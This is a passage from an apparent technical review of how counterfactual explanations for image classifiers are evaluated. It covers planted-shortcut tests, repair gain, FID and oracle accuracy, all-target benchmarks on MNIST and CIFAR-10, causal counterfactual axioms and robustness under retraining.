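The *dominant rate* compares what the counterfactuals change with what the classifier uses. Suppose the classifier follows the background in 90% of the cases where background and square disagree. If the background is the main change in 45% of the counterfactuals, the dominant rate is 45/90, or 50%. The rate exceeds 100% if a method changes the dominant feature more often than the classifier relies on it. The DiDAE paper therefore replaces the ratio r with exp(−|ln r|), which penalises ratios above and below 100% equally.

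*Gain* measures whether the counterfactuals help to repair the classifier. *Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the repair procedure, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation. A teacher compares each counterfactual with its original. If only the shortcut changed, the counterfactual is added to the training data with the original's label. For example, if erasing the tag from a smiling portrait makes the classifier answer "not smiling", the edited portrait is added as "smiling". After enough such examples, the tag no longer predicts the label.

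The teacher can be a person, but most of these experiments use an oracle classifier, which can make thousands of judgements and repeat them exactly. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, also use the teacher to decide when to stop. Ordinary validation accuracy can be misleading because the validation images contain the same shortcut as the training images, so they track the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class.

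Gain is the share of errors that the repair removes, measured on test images without the planted correlation:

gain = (accuracy after − accuracy before) / (1 − accuracy before)

If accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, the gain is 50%, because the error rate halves. A method gains little if it returns faint noise. It also gains little if it always changes hair color and gender together, because turning blond women into dark-haired men adds no blond men to the training data.

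### What the methods revealed

The table gives the results for ResNet-18, a small standard network, as percentages. FastDiME is a faster variant of DiME that estimates the clean image in one step.

| Planted shortcut | Method | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag on portraits | ACE | 34.0 | 55.9 | 70.0 | 37.8 |
| | DiME | 88.5 | 12.4 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
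| | FastDiME | 57.5 | 14.8 | 86.6 | 8.3 |
| | SCE | 94.0 | 100.0 | 81.7 | 69.6 |
| Background in Square | ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| | DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| | FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
| | SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |
| Hospital in Camelyon17 | ACE | 56.5 | 29.2 | 12.8 | 7.0 |
| | DiME | 93.0 | 44.6 | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| | FastDiME | 77.5 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 16.3 |
| | SCE | 53.0 | 100.0 | 64.8 | 22.0 |

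On the tagged portraits, DiME and SCE flip the classifier's decision at similar rates, but far fewer of DiME's flips also change the copy's decision. Out of 1,000 faces, DiME would flip the classifier's decision on 885, and only about 110 of those images would also flip the copy's. SCE would flip 940, and all of them would also flip the copy's decision. DiME did much better on a smile classifier without a planted tag, where 91.0% of its flips also changed the copy's decision. A good score on ordinary portraits is therefore weak evidence of how a method behaves when the classifier relies on a shortcut.

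On Square, DiME's dominant rate was zero, so none of its successful images revealed the background. ACE had a perfect non-adversarial rate there, but this is almost meaningless because ACE flipped only 3.4% of the images.

SCE's lead is smaller on the tissue images, the most realistic of the three tests. Every SCE flip carried over, but SCE flipped only 53% of the patches. DiME flipped 93.0%, and 44.6% of those flips carried over, which is 41% of all patches, compared with 47% for FastDiME. SCE's lead on the tagged portraits also shrank when Bender and colleagues replaced ResNet-18 with a vision transformer. SCE's gain fell to 30.9% and its non-adversarial rate to 63.9%, although both were still the highest.

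An ablation, in which the researchers removed one part of SCE at a time, shows what each part contributes on Square:

| Version of SCE | Flip rate | Non-adversarial rate | Dominant rate | Diversity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 95.5 | 93.4 |
| No diffusion model | 48.5 | 41.4 | 55.1 | 74.8 | 32.8 |
| No repainting or penalty on large changes | 100.0 | 93.6 | 25.8 | 6.5 | 68.7 |
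| No smooth copy | 2.0 | 50.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 0.0 |
| No lock | 98.0 | 89.0 | 90.5 | 7.4 | 89.9 |

Diversity is one minus the cosine similarity between the changes in two counterfactuals for the same image, so identical changes score zero. The smooth copy matters most, since the search almost never succeeds without it. The lock greatly increases diversity but raises gain by only 3.5 points, probably because Square has only one shortcut to repair.

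### A scoring model much like the search model

SCE follows the gradient of one distilled copy of the classifier, and the non-adversarial rate then tests its images on another. The two copies start from different random weights but learn to imitate the same classifier, so a change that works on one is likely to work on the other, even if the original classifier mainly responds to something else. DiME and ACE don't have this advantage because they follow the original's gradient. The rate can also count a faithful image as adversarial if the image reveals a pattern that the original responds to but the copies failed to learn.

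The ablation partly answers this objection. When SCE searched on the smooth copy without the diffusion model, only 41.4% of its flips carried over, so searching on a copy does not guarantee a high score. The ablation can't show how much the copy adds to the score, because SCE without the copy flipped too few images for a comparison.

Gain is a more independent check because its final step measures accuracy on real images and does not use a distilled copy. On the tagged portraits, SCE's gain was 69.6%, compared with 37.8% for ACE and 3.0% for DiME, which is good evidence that SCE's images exposed the tag often enough to repair the classifier. But gain measures how useful the images are for training, not how faithful they are. An editor that erased tags from random portraits without using the classifier could produce equally useful training images.

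Gain also varies with the experimental setup. When Bender and colleagues reran the older methods for the DiDAE paper, SCE's gain on Square was 90.6%, close to the earlier 93.4%, but DiME's rose from 9.3% to 69.1% and FastDiME's from −3.3% to 66.3%. SCE's lead over DiME fell from 84 points to about 22. In the new runs, DiME produced a flip that carried over for only 8.0% of the images, yet its images removed most of the classifier's errors. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that a few reasonable images may be enough to repair a classifier on simple data.

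The same paper illustrates the objection with the blond-hair task, where SCE's flips carried over for 96.5% of the portraits, the best result of any method, but its gain was only 23.4%. Many of its images showed masks and textures that do not belong on a face. Bender and colleagues compare such edits to a universal adversarial pattern, which fools every classifier trained on the same data and so passes the non-adversarial test.

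Gain therefore supports SCE's lead as a repair tool, most clearly on the tagged portraits, but a non-adversarial rate of 100% still does not measure faithfulness. A fairer test would use classifiers in which the researchers had set the reliance on each feature, and would compare each image directly with that known reliance.

### Editing along dictionary directions

DiDAE does not search with gradients. It uses a foundation model, a large network pretrained on broad data, to turn an image into a list of numbers z. A dictionary contains directions vₖ in this space, ideally one for each concept, and the coefficient cₖ says how strongly the image shows concept k. A counterfactual changes one coefficient:

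z′ = z + (c′ₖ − cₖ) · vₖ

The new value c′ₖ is the highest or lowest value among validation images. A diffusion model turns z′ back into a picture, reusing noise recovered from the original image, which helps preserve pose, layout and texture.

To choose between the highest and lowest value, DiDAE fits a linear approximation P(z) = w·z + b to the classifier's score. The move along vₖ that would reach the approximate boundary is

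δ* = −P(z) / (w·vₖ)

For example, if P(z) = 2 and w·vₖ = −0.5, the coefficient would have to rise by 4. If the validation images allow a rise of only 3, this concept alone can't change the approximate decision.

DiDAE is fast because each counterfactual needs only one edit and one pass through the decoder. On one A100 graphics processor, it made 47.8 counterfactuals per second on Square, while SCE made about 0.02. On the tissue images, DiDAE made 0.35 per second, which was 17 times as fast as SCE.

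DiDAE's average gain was 77.0% on Square, 35.5% on blond hair and 35.0% on the tissue images, compared with 90.6%, 23.4% and 22.2% for SCE. The tissue comparison is uncertain because DiDAE's result varied by 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run.

DiDAE also had an advantage on the blond-hair task because its dictionary for that task contained only two directions, fitted to the labels for blond hair and for male. It therefore received the planted shortcut as one of two options, while SCE had to find it among all possible changes to a portrait. On Square, a dictionary built without labels gave almost the same gain as one built with them (78.2% against 79.2% in a single run), but Square has only four factors, and real photographs have many more.

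When a classifier uses several concepts, changing only one may not change its decision. For example, if a portrait's hair turns blond but the face still looks male, a classifier that uses both features receives conflicting evidence. A flip rate counts the unchanged decision as a failure, even though it is informative.

### Finding a shortcut in a large dictionary

DiDAE can also search a dictionary of thousands of directions for the ones that a classifier uses. A sparse linear model first selects a few candidates. DiDAE then edits images along each candidate direction and counts a "verified flip" only if the real classifier changes its decision on the edited image and applying the foundation model to that image confirms that the intended concept changed in the right direction.

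Bender and colleagues tested this on a classifier that distinguishes fireboats from lifeboats in ImageNet photographs. Fireboats often spray water, so the researchers made the water jet a strong shortcut by keeping only training images of fireboats with a jet and lifeboats without one. The search ranked the water jet first among 6,144 directions, with 92 verified flips. Verification affected the ranking, as a direction automatically labelled "hertfordshire" had the second-most flips under the linear approximation, 309, but only 4 passed.

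After repair, average accuracy across the four combinations of boat and jet rose from 95.5% to 98.1%. Most of the improvement was on images without a jet, where accuracy rose from 93.4% to 98.1%. This would be expected if the classifier had relied on the jet.

The test was easier than a real search in that the researchers knew a single direction could represent the shortcut, because they had selected the training images with the dictionary's own water-jet direction. A natural shortcut might be spread over several directions or missing from the dictionary. In a related experiment on blond hair, deleting the single direction for the shortcut from the foundation model's features gained only 22.6%, compared with 70.6% for repair with counterfactuals. The researchers conclude that the model stores a concept in several overlapping directions.

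They also applied the search to a classifier that distinguishes freight from passenger railway cars and has no planted shortcut. The top direction changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence. The second was train tracks, a previously unreported shortcut, and the third was graffiti, which earlier researchers had already linked to freight cars. The counterfactuals showed that "tracks" was an inaccurate name for the second direction, which represents a central view down a receding track, often with no car in it. The classifier labels such an empty track "freight car".

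The evidence for this shortcut is weaker than for the water jet. Many of the edits redrew the whole scene instead of adding rails, so something else in the new picture may have changed the decision. The first author decided which directions were spurious. On real photographs with tracks, the classifier got only one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars wrong. Repair raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, which removed 21.6% of the remaining error, but with so few errors a handful of photographs can produce a gain of that size.

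### Other tests with known answers

Researchers were looking for ways to expose shortcuts before SCE. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations With Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodriguez (2021) argued that obvious changes tell developers little. The paper's method, DiVE, directs its search towards less influential features. For example, if changing the skin colour in a portrait alters a decision that should not depend on it, the developer has found a racial bias.

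In *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Velazquez, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) objected to comparing methods on CelebA because its 40 labels leave out much of what a portrait shows and some, such as "Attractive", are subjective. The score misses any change a counterfactual makes to something unlabelled. They therefore created artificial images that their labels describe completely, so that every change is measurable. The Square dataset applies the same principle with four factors. Two4Two, a set of computer-generated animals with planted biases, is used for a similar purpose in studies with people.

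More complex artificial images can test whether a method separates many concepts at once. For the DiDAE paper, Bender and colleagues made images that each contain about four numbers from a set of a thousand three-digit numbers. The classifier had to detect 128, but 713 usually appeared with it. The search ranked these two numbers first and found no verified flips for any other direction. Repair raised the classifier's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

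The relevant and spurious features are also partly known for some real images. The 2025 paper on Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation includes microscope images of follicles in rat ovaries, with masks that mark both kinds of feature. Toxicologists count these follicles by type to test chemicals. The 2023 paper shows a valid change from "growing" to "primordial" that removes the granulosa cells around the follicle, which experts would recognise as a real change of type.

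*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to vision-language models, which answer questions about images and can give reasons in words. It edits the evidence that a model cites and then repeats the question. In one example, a model identified a racket by its strings. After the strings were replaced with a solid surface, it gave the same answer and still cited strings. A model passes if its new answer and reasons both fit the edited image, and the answer may stay the same if other evidence still supports it. On 300 image-question pairs, six models from 2024 and 2025 averaged between 0.44 and 0.60 out of 1, with Gemini 2.5 Flash the highest. A language model did the scoring. Two people who checked 100 of the edits agreed with each other on 88, and the automatic score matched their shared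 verdict on 83 of those. Scores still depend on the choice of scoring model. In an earlier version with 120 pairs, *Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025), the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when a different model extracted the cited evidence and judged the answers. A failure is evidence that the stated reasons do not match the model's behaviour, though even when a model passes, those reasons may not have caused its answer.

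### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Planted shortcuts tend to be simple and strong. The copyright tag always sits in the same corner, and in the DiDAE experiments the shortcut agreed with the label in 98% or 100% of the training images. A natural shortcut may be a slight difference in contrast, or a combination of pose and lighting that predicts the label only 60% of the time. We can't estimate from results on the tag or on Square how likely a method is to find such a natural shortcut.

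The scores also cover only the features that someone chose to measure. On Camelyon17, the oracle classifier for the SCE experiments reports only cancer and hospital. If a counterfactual changed a third feature that the tissue classifier also used, such as image sharpness, neither output would identify it. The repair procedure has a similar limit, because its teacher must recognise that an image still belongs to its original class. An oracle classifier can do this after training on data without the shortcut, but collecting such data requires knowing about the shortcut. A human expert doesn't need that knowledge but may miss a faint change.

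A method must also be able to generate the shortcut. In most of these experiments, the generative model was trained on the same kind of images as the classifier, so its training data included the tag or the hospital's staining. The training data for a general pretrained generator or a public dictionary may not include a mark left by one clinic's scanner.

Finally, the number of planted shortcuts is small. DiDAE's search recovered the known shortcut in three tests: the water jet, the number 713, and the natural surroundings in photographs of crocodiles and lizards. Even if these three were a random sample of all shortcuts, a method that missed 63% of them would still find all three about 5% of the time. A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has no shortcut. When a search suggests one, new photographs can test it. For the railway classifier, these would show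 passenger cars at the end of a long, visible track, and freight cars with no track in view.

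## Benchmark scores on standard image datasets

Most papers test counterfactual methods on ordinary photographs with no planted shortcut, so they cannot check the counterfactual images against features the classifier is known to use. They report scores for validity, distance and realism. A method can score well on most of these measures while revealing little about the classifier.

### Validity, distance and side effects

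The usual score for validity is the flip rate. A related score, COUT, tracks the classifier's output as the original image gradually changes into the counterfactual. It ranges from −1 to 1 and is high if the classifier switches to the target class early. Both scores come from the explained classifier, but neither identifies the features that changed its decision. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, penalised changes to features that an auxiliary model had marked as spurious. As they strengthened the penalty, the flip rate and COUT both fell. They infer that changes to spurious features caused many of the earlier flips. If so, the penalty made the counterfactuals less faithful, because it hid spurious features that the classifier used.

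Proximity scores average the distance between each original image and its counterfactual, measured either in pixels, as ‖x′ − x‖ₚ, or with a perceptual metric. LPIPS, the most common perceptual metric, compares the activations that patches of the two images produce in a pretrained network, and it matches human perception better than pixel differences do. A small distance doesn't show that the change affects the classifier's output, since a method that returned every image unedited would have a distance of zero.

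For portraits, many papers also report MNAC, the mean number of attributes changed. A separate network labels attributes such as makeup or a beard in both images, and MNAC counts the labels that differ. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also reports CD, which measures how far the changes depart from the way attributes normally vary together. Low values are better if the edit should isolate one feature. But if a smile classifier also responds to makeup, a faithful counterfactual may have to change the makeup, which raises its MNAC. Such counts also miss any change that has no label, as Velazquez and colleagues objected.

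### Realism and the generative model

The standard realism score is the Fréchet inception distance, FID. Inception V3, a pretrained network, turns each image into a list of features, and FID compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of these features in two sets of images:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^(1/2))

In counterfactual research, FID usually compares original images with their edited versions. Returning every photograph unedited would therefore give a perfect FID of zero, and any method that leaves most pixels unchanged has an advantage. Split FID (sFID) reduces this problem by dividing both sets in half, comparing edited images from one half with originals from the other, and averaging over ten random splits. Unedited photographs would still score very well because they are real. The name sFID is also ambiguous, because *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with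 Diffusion Models* describes it as comparing local windows of the images.

*FiRe* (2026) attributes the popularity of diffusion methods to their strong image priors, meaning what the diffusion model has learned about how images look. The model learns this from photographs, not from the classifier, so a good FID may show only that the generator is good.

Two experiments with CLEAR show how FID can improve without the counterfactuals explaining the classifier any better. CLEAR edits a latent code with a flow-matching model and adds the classifier's gradient at each step, weakening any part of the gradient that points against the generator's direction of movement. On smiles in CelebA-HQ, a higher-resolution set of celebrity portraits, FID was 4.47 with the full gradient and 2.18 with the weakened one. The flip rate hardly changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%, while COUT fell from 0.71 to 0.65. Weakening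 the gradient made the images more realistic by reducing the classifier's influence on the edits relative to the generator's.

CLEAR's last step pastes the original pixels back everywhere outside the region selected for editing. Without this step, FID was 3.52 and the flip rate was still 99.6%, so the step lowers FID by 38%. It removes reconstruction errors, but, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, perfect preservation outside the region does not show that the right region was edited.

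### Oracle classifiers and the 2023 ImageNet evaluation

A picture that really shows a leopard should look like a leopard to other classifiers too. Väth, Frühwald and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, used this idea in the first large test of diffusion counterfactuals on ImageNet. For an explained classifier f and an oracle classifier o, they measured

target accuracy = share of counterfactuals with f(x′) = y′

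oracle target accuracy = share of counterfactuals with o(x′) = y′

Target accuracy is another name for the flip rate. Väth and colleagues rejected an older score that measured how often two classifiers, f and o, agree, because they can agree even when a counterfactual fails, for example when both still classify the image as "cheetah".

One study tested the main components of DVCE, which combines the explained classifier's gradient with that of an adversarially robust one. It started from 50 photographs in each of six classes and altered each photograph toward eleven target classes. With seven classifiers and four versions of the method, this produced 92,400 images. One of the seven classifiers was an untrained network with random weights, included as a control. The table gives percentages for the target most similar to each original class, such as "leopard" for a cheetah. The ranges cover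 the different oracles.

| Explained classifier | Flip rate | Oracles see target class | Flip rate without robust gradient | Oracles see target class without robust gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | 84 | 66–76 | 84 | 65–76 |
| AlexNet | 99 | 32–43 | 98 | 3–10 |
| U-Net encoder | 99 | 36–57 | 95 | 5–30 |
| ConvNeXt | 95 | 28–54 | 83 | 1–20 |
| Swin transformer | 90 | 30–64 | 71 | 1–28 |
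| SimCLR | 45 | 7–20 | 57 | 1–3 |
| Untrained network | 0 | 14–23 | 0 | 0–4 |

For AlexNet, the U-Net encoder, ConvNeXt and the Swin transformer, the method flipped at least 90% of the decisions. On average, the oracles classified only 43% of these images as the target class. The robust ResNet-50 was the only model whose counterfactuals most oracles classified as the target class.

The untrained network never predicted the target class, yet the oracles assigned up to 23% of its images to that class. The robust classifier's gradient had added features of the target class, and without that gradient the figure fell to 4% or less. These images were also about as realistic as AlexNet's, with an FID of 1.18 compared with 1.16. A set of images can therefore have a good FID, and an oracle can assign some of them to the target class, even though they explain nothing about the network. Väth and colleagues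 recommend discarding every image that the explained classifier does not assign to the target class.

The robust gradient also accounts for most of the oracle agreement on the trained networks. When ConvNeXt was the explained classifier, the Swin transformer assigned the target class to 54% of the images with the robust gradient and 20% without it. Oracle agreement, like FID, may reflect an auxiliary model instead of the explained classifier.

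The flip rate also depended on the target class. For the Swin transformer, it fell from 90% to 55% when the target was one of the ten less similar classes, such as guacamole for a cheetah. Väth and colleagues doubt that counterfactuals between such distant classes are useful.

### Failed counterfactuals or unreliable classifiers?

Most of these images fail as counterfactuals if a counterfactual has to show a real member of the target class. Väth and colleagues use this standard when they call the images adversarial examples, but they warn against blaming the method. In their view, the low oracle scores show that most of the classifiers rely on features that are not important to the class. The method would then have worked as intended, by exposing a reason for users to trust these classifiers less.

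The scores fit both interpretations, because an oracle's score only measures how a different network classifies the image. The robust ResNet-50 classifies 57.9% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, so it would probably misclassify some counterfactuals even if they showed perfect leopards. Such errors cannot explain the whole gap, since ConvNeXt classifies 87.8% of ordinary images correctly but assigned the target class to only 38% of AlexNet's counterfactuals. Another possibility is that the two networks use similar features, but the images lie just past AlexNet's decision boundary and just short of ConvNeXt's.

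An experiment by Cao and colleagues shows why the purpose of counterfactual images matters. They trained a weak classifier on a fifth of a collection of galaxy photographs, and it reached 81.1% accuracy. They then made counterfactuals for its training images, labelled them with the target class, and retrained the classifier with these added. Ordinary counterfactuals, which stop soon after the decision changes, lowered accuracy to 79.7%. Counterfactuals that continued further into the target class raised it to 82.4%. Many of the ordinary ones were evidently poor examples of their new class, which makes them bad training data, though they are still good evidence of what the weak classifier accepts.

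Choosing between the two interpretations requires evidence about the features themselves, which planted shortcuts provide. The non-adversarial rate from those experiments is less useful because it also depends on a second network.

### Every target class on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Many papers test only one target class per image, often an easy one. *Does Target Class Matter?* (Kareem, Bosman and colleagues, 2026) instead tests every possible target for 100 images, using five methods and nine networks. Six networks classified MNIST digits, and three classified CIFAR-10 photographs.

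Alibi-CF follows the 2017 search without a generative model. Alibi-Proto-CF adds an autoencoder and a prototype, a typical encoding of the target class that guides the search. The other three methods search the latent space of a GAN. Min-Edit searches for a latent code whose image is classified as the target class, and C-Min-Edit also penalises distance from the original. PIECE identifies features of the original that would be unusual in the target class and searches for an image without them.

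The table shows the percentage of all image–target pairs for which each method succeeded and the percentage of images for which it reached at least one target.

| Method | MNIST, all targets | MNIST, at least one | CIFAR-10, all targets | CIFAR-10, at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 68.7 | 98.8 | 99.3 | 100.0 |
| Min-Edit | 61.7 | 97.6 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| PIECE | 27.2 | 78.8 | 75.5 | 99.0 |
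| Alibi-CF | 60.6 | 76.6 | 91.7 | 100.0 |
| Alibi-Proto-CF | 67.2 | 100.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |

Alibi-Proto-CF fails on about a third of all targets, but it could achieve near-perfect success in a test with one convenient target per image. Some class changes are much easier than others. On MNIST, PIECE turned a 4 into a 9 in 57% of attempts, a 9 into a 4 in 33%, and a 7 into a 6 in only 9%.

Many failures were timeouts, but even excluding those, PIECE turned a 7 into a 6 in only 17% of cases. Kareem and colleagues suspect that restrictive search settings and bugs in the published code also contributed. Alibi-CF failed almost completely on one MNIST network whose weights they had converted between software libraries, which lowers its average. For most other networks, they trained a separate copy in each library, so the methods did not always explain identical classifiers. The success rates therefore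 reflect the particular implementations as much as the methods themselves.

Kareem and colleagues then compared several measures of plausibility. IM1 and IM2 use autoencoders, which reproduce images like those in their training data better than other images. With one autoencoder for the original class, one for the target class and one for all classes, the scores are

IM1 = ‖x′ − AE_target(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_original(x′)‖² + ε)

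IM2 = ‖AE_target(x′) − AE_all(x′)‖² / (‖x′‖₁ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Lower is better for both. IM1 is low if the target-class autoencoder reproduces the counterfactual more accurately than the original-class one does. IM2 is low if the target-class and all-class autoencoders give similar results. Kareem and colleagues cite earlier findings that IM2 is hard to interpret and barely reacts to images from outside the training distribution. A third measure compares each counterfactual with real images of the target class by structural similarity, so higher is better.

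Their own proposal is Moran's index, a statistic from geography that measures whether neighbouring values resemble each other:

I = (n / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of pixels, x̄ is their mean value, wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixels i and j touch, including at corners, and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the wᵢⱼ. The index is near 1 for smooth patches, near 0 for random noise and near −1 for a checkerboard. In one example, the original image of a 7 had an index of 0.72. Three methods turned it into a 3 with an index between 0.69 and 0.73, but the version from Alibi-Proto-CF had a checkerboard pattern in one corner and an index of 0.45.

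The measures ranked the methods differently. Alibi-Proto-CF had the best average IM1 on both datasets, but the worst structural similarity and Moran's index. Across individual MNIST counterfactuals, the rank correlation with structural similarity was 0.01 for IM1 and 0.26 for Moran's index. Alibi-Proto-CF may have scored well on IM1 partly because it uses an autoencoder in its search and so optimises something close to what IM1 measures.

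Moran's index can detect coarse noise but does not measure whether a digit looks like the target class. On MNIST, Alibi-CF changed the images least and had an average index of 0.68, almost the same as the best methods' 0.70. A barely changed image keeps the original's smoothness, so an adversarial example with very faint noise would also score well.

All these images are tiny. A 224 by 224 colour image contains 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 photograph and 192 times as many as an MNIST digit. The linear example in the theory section showed that the changes that flip a decision can be much fainter when there are more inputs. Success on digits is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on larger images, though some papers on new methods, such as *CounterFlow*, still report results only on these two datasets.

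### Tests for causal image models

Other research uses "counterfactual" to mean what a particular image would have looked like if one of its causes had been different. For example, if a portrait's subject had been older, the hair might also have been grey, because age affects hair colour. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma, 2020) distinguishes these causal counterfactuals from the kind described so far, which alter a classifier's decision.

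*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) derives three tests from the formal definition of causal counterfactuals. Let g(x, a, a*) be the image that a model produces when it changes the attributes of image x from a to a*, and let d be a distance between images.

- **Composition:** changing nothing should return the original. The error is d(x, g(x, a, a)).
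- **Reversibility:** changing an attribute and then changing it back should also return the original. The error is d(x, g(g(x, a, a*), a*, a)).
- **Effectiveness:** the new image should have the new attributes. An oracle classifier estimates them from the image, and the test compares its answer with a*.

No single test is enough to judge a counterfactual model. On coloured MNIST digits, a baseline that always returned its input had perfect composition and reversibility, but showed the intended digit only 10.5% of the time. A generator that drew a new digit without using the input showed the intended digit 97.1% of the time, but had the worst composition and reversibility. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) concludes that the three tests cannot identify the best model unless one model scores best on all of them.

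Monteiro and colleagues found the same trade-off on CelebA-HQ portraits, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. When their model kept all 42 groups of latent variables from the original image, the composition error was 3.7 and the effectiveness score (F1, at most 1) for smiling was 0.85. When it kept only 8, the score rose to 0.93 but the error rose to 20.9.

Measuring effectiveness also requires an accurate oracle. When Monteiro and colleagues trained the oracle on digits whose colour nearly always matched the digit, its accuracy on unbiased images fell from 99.2% to 90.7%. Resampling the training data to remove this correlation raised it to 96.7%. An oracle used to evaluate explanations can learn the same kind of shortcut.

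*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) extends the earlier tests with measures of realism and of how little the image changes. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) leaves out the composition test on the grounds that it is ill-defined for guided diffusion.

The function g contains no classifier to explain, so its outputs, like He and Gori's images, can be used to study a classifier only as test inputs. Dash and colleagues changed attributes in portraits and gave the edited images to a classifier that predicted attractiveness. The classifier was biased with respect to pale skin but not wearing a necklace. Composition is also useful for checking explanation methods that search a latent space, because it measures their reconstruction errors.

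### Results at higher resolution, 2025–2026

One of the newest comparisons, by Zeng and colleagues, uses images of 256 by 256 pixels. The table shows some of their results for smiles in CelebA-HQ and for changes between sorrel horses and zebras in ImageNet. MaskDiME is a 2026 variant of DiME that limits edits to a region it updates as it runs.

| Method | Smile: FID | Smile: sFID | Smile: MNAC | Smile: COUT | Smile: flip rate (%) | Zebra: FID | Zebra: flip rate (%) |
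|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 18.1 | 27.7 | 2.63 | 0.65 | 97.0 | 222.9 | 0.0 |
| ACE (l₁) | 3.2 | 20.2 | 1.56 | 0.55 | 95.0 | 84.5 | 47.0 |
| RCSB | 3.0 | 20.0 | 1.22 | 0.83 | 98.9 | 8.0 | 94.7 |
| MaskDiME | 2.5 | 18.1 | 1.41 | 0.69 | 99.4 | 32.5 | 99.7 |
| CLEAR | 2.2 | 17.4 | 1.30 | 0.65 | 99.6 | 24.3 | 99.9 |

CLEAR is also 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME and 58 times as fast as DiME. Flip rates on smiles are now so close to 100% that they hardly separate the newer methods. Horses and zebras are a harder test. DiME flipped 97% of the smile decisions but none of the horse and zebra decisions. No method is best on every score. Of the five in the table, RCSB has the best FID on zebras and the best COUT on smiles, but flips fewer decisions than MaskDiME or CLEAR. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals for Visual Explanation* reports a flip rate of 100% for smiles in ordinary CelebA,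 but an FID of 9.8, compared with 1.3 for ACE.

Cao and colleagues tested LeapFactual on face images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. After five partial edits per face, 70.6% of the images reached the target class, and after twenty, 99.3% did. The LPIPS distance rose only from 0.149 to 0.180, compared with 0.555 between two random faces. All the faces came from a generator, so the experiment does not show how well the method handles real photographs.

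None of these comparisons tests which features the classifier uses, and their scores vary between papers. For smiles in CelebA-HQ, Zeng and colleagues list a flip rate of 95.0% for ACE, but Qiao and colleagues measured 77.5%, also at 256 by 256 pixels. For DiME, the two papers give COUT scores of 0.65 and −0.28. With differences this large for the same method, a lead of a few tenths of a point in flip rate or FID is hard to interpret.

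## Tests under noise, retraining and deliberate manipulation

Benchmark scores usually come from one trained classifier and one unaltered set of photographs. In practice, a clinic may retrain its classifier, and a doctor may photograph the same mole twice. Researchers therefore make small, deliberate changes to either the classifier or the photographs and check whether the counterfactuals still hold. Most of this work uses tabular data, such as loan records, so its results may not apply to images.

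### Four kinds of change

The survey by Jiang and colleagues sorts 35 papers by the kind of change they study:

| Kind of change | What the test alters | What should stay the same | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes | The model, usually by retraining it | The class of the counterfactual | 18 |
| Model multiplicity | The choice between equally accurate models | The class of the counterfactual | 3 |
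| Noisy execution | The counterfactual, slightly | The class of the counterfactual | 9 |
| Input changes | The original input, slightly | The counterfactual itself | 5 |

Input changes test stability, and the other three kinds test robustness.

To test *model changes*, researchers generate counterfactuals with the original model, retrain it, and give the same counterfactuals to the new versions. They may retrain on new data, on part of the old data, or from different random starting weights. The invalidation rate of a counterfactual x′ is the share of new versions that classify it differently:

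IR(x′) = E over θ′ of [ 1 if f(x′; θ′) ≠ f(x′; θ), otherwise 0 ]

Here θ stands for the original weights and θ′ for the weights after retraining. A related measure, validity after retraining, is the share of counterfactuals that the retrained model assigns to the target class.

*Model multiplicity* means that several models can be about equally accurate but disagree about individual cases. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (Kinjo, 2025) gives the example of a loan applicant who would need to earn £5,000 more under one model and £15,000 more under another. The test is the same as for retraining, except that the models may have entirely different architectures. Kinjo looks for counterfactuals that cannot be made better for one model without becoming worse for another. According to Jiang and colleagues, plausible counterfactuals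 remain valid when the model is switched more often than the nearest ones do, but still fail often.

*Noisy execution* matters because people rarely carry out advice exactly. An applicant whose counterfactual shows a raise of £5,342.04 will probably get a slightly different one, and someone who retakes a photograph without glare will not reproduce the counterfactual pixel for pixel. One test adds random noise to the counterfactual many times and counts how often its class changes. A stricter test uses an adversarial attack to find the smallest change that undoes the counterfactual. The two tests can give very different results on images. In the linear portrait example, the counterfactual withstood random noise but not a deliberately chosen change. Jiang and colleagues cite a finding that, for linear models, robustness to noise and robustness to retraining are generally unrelated.

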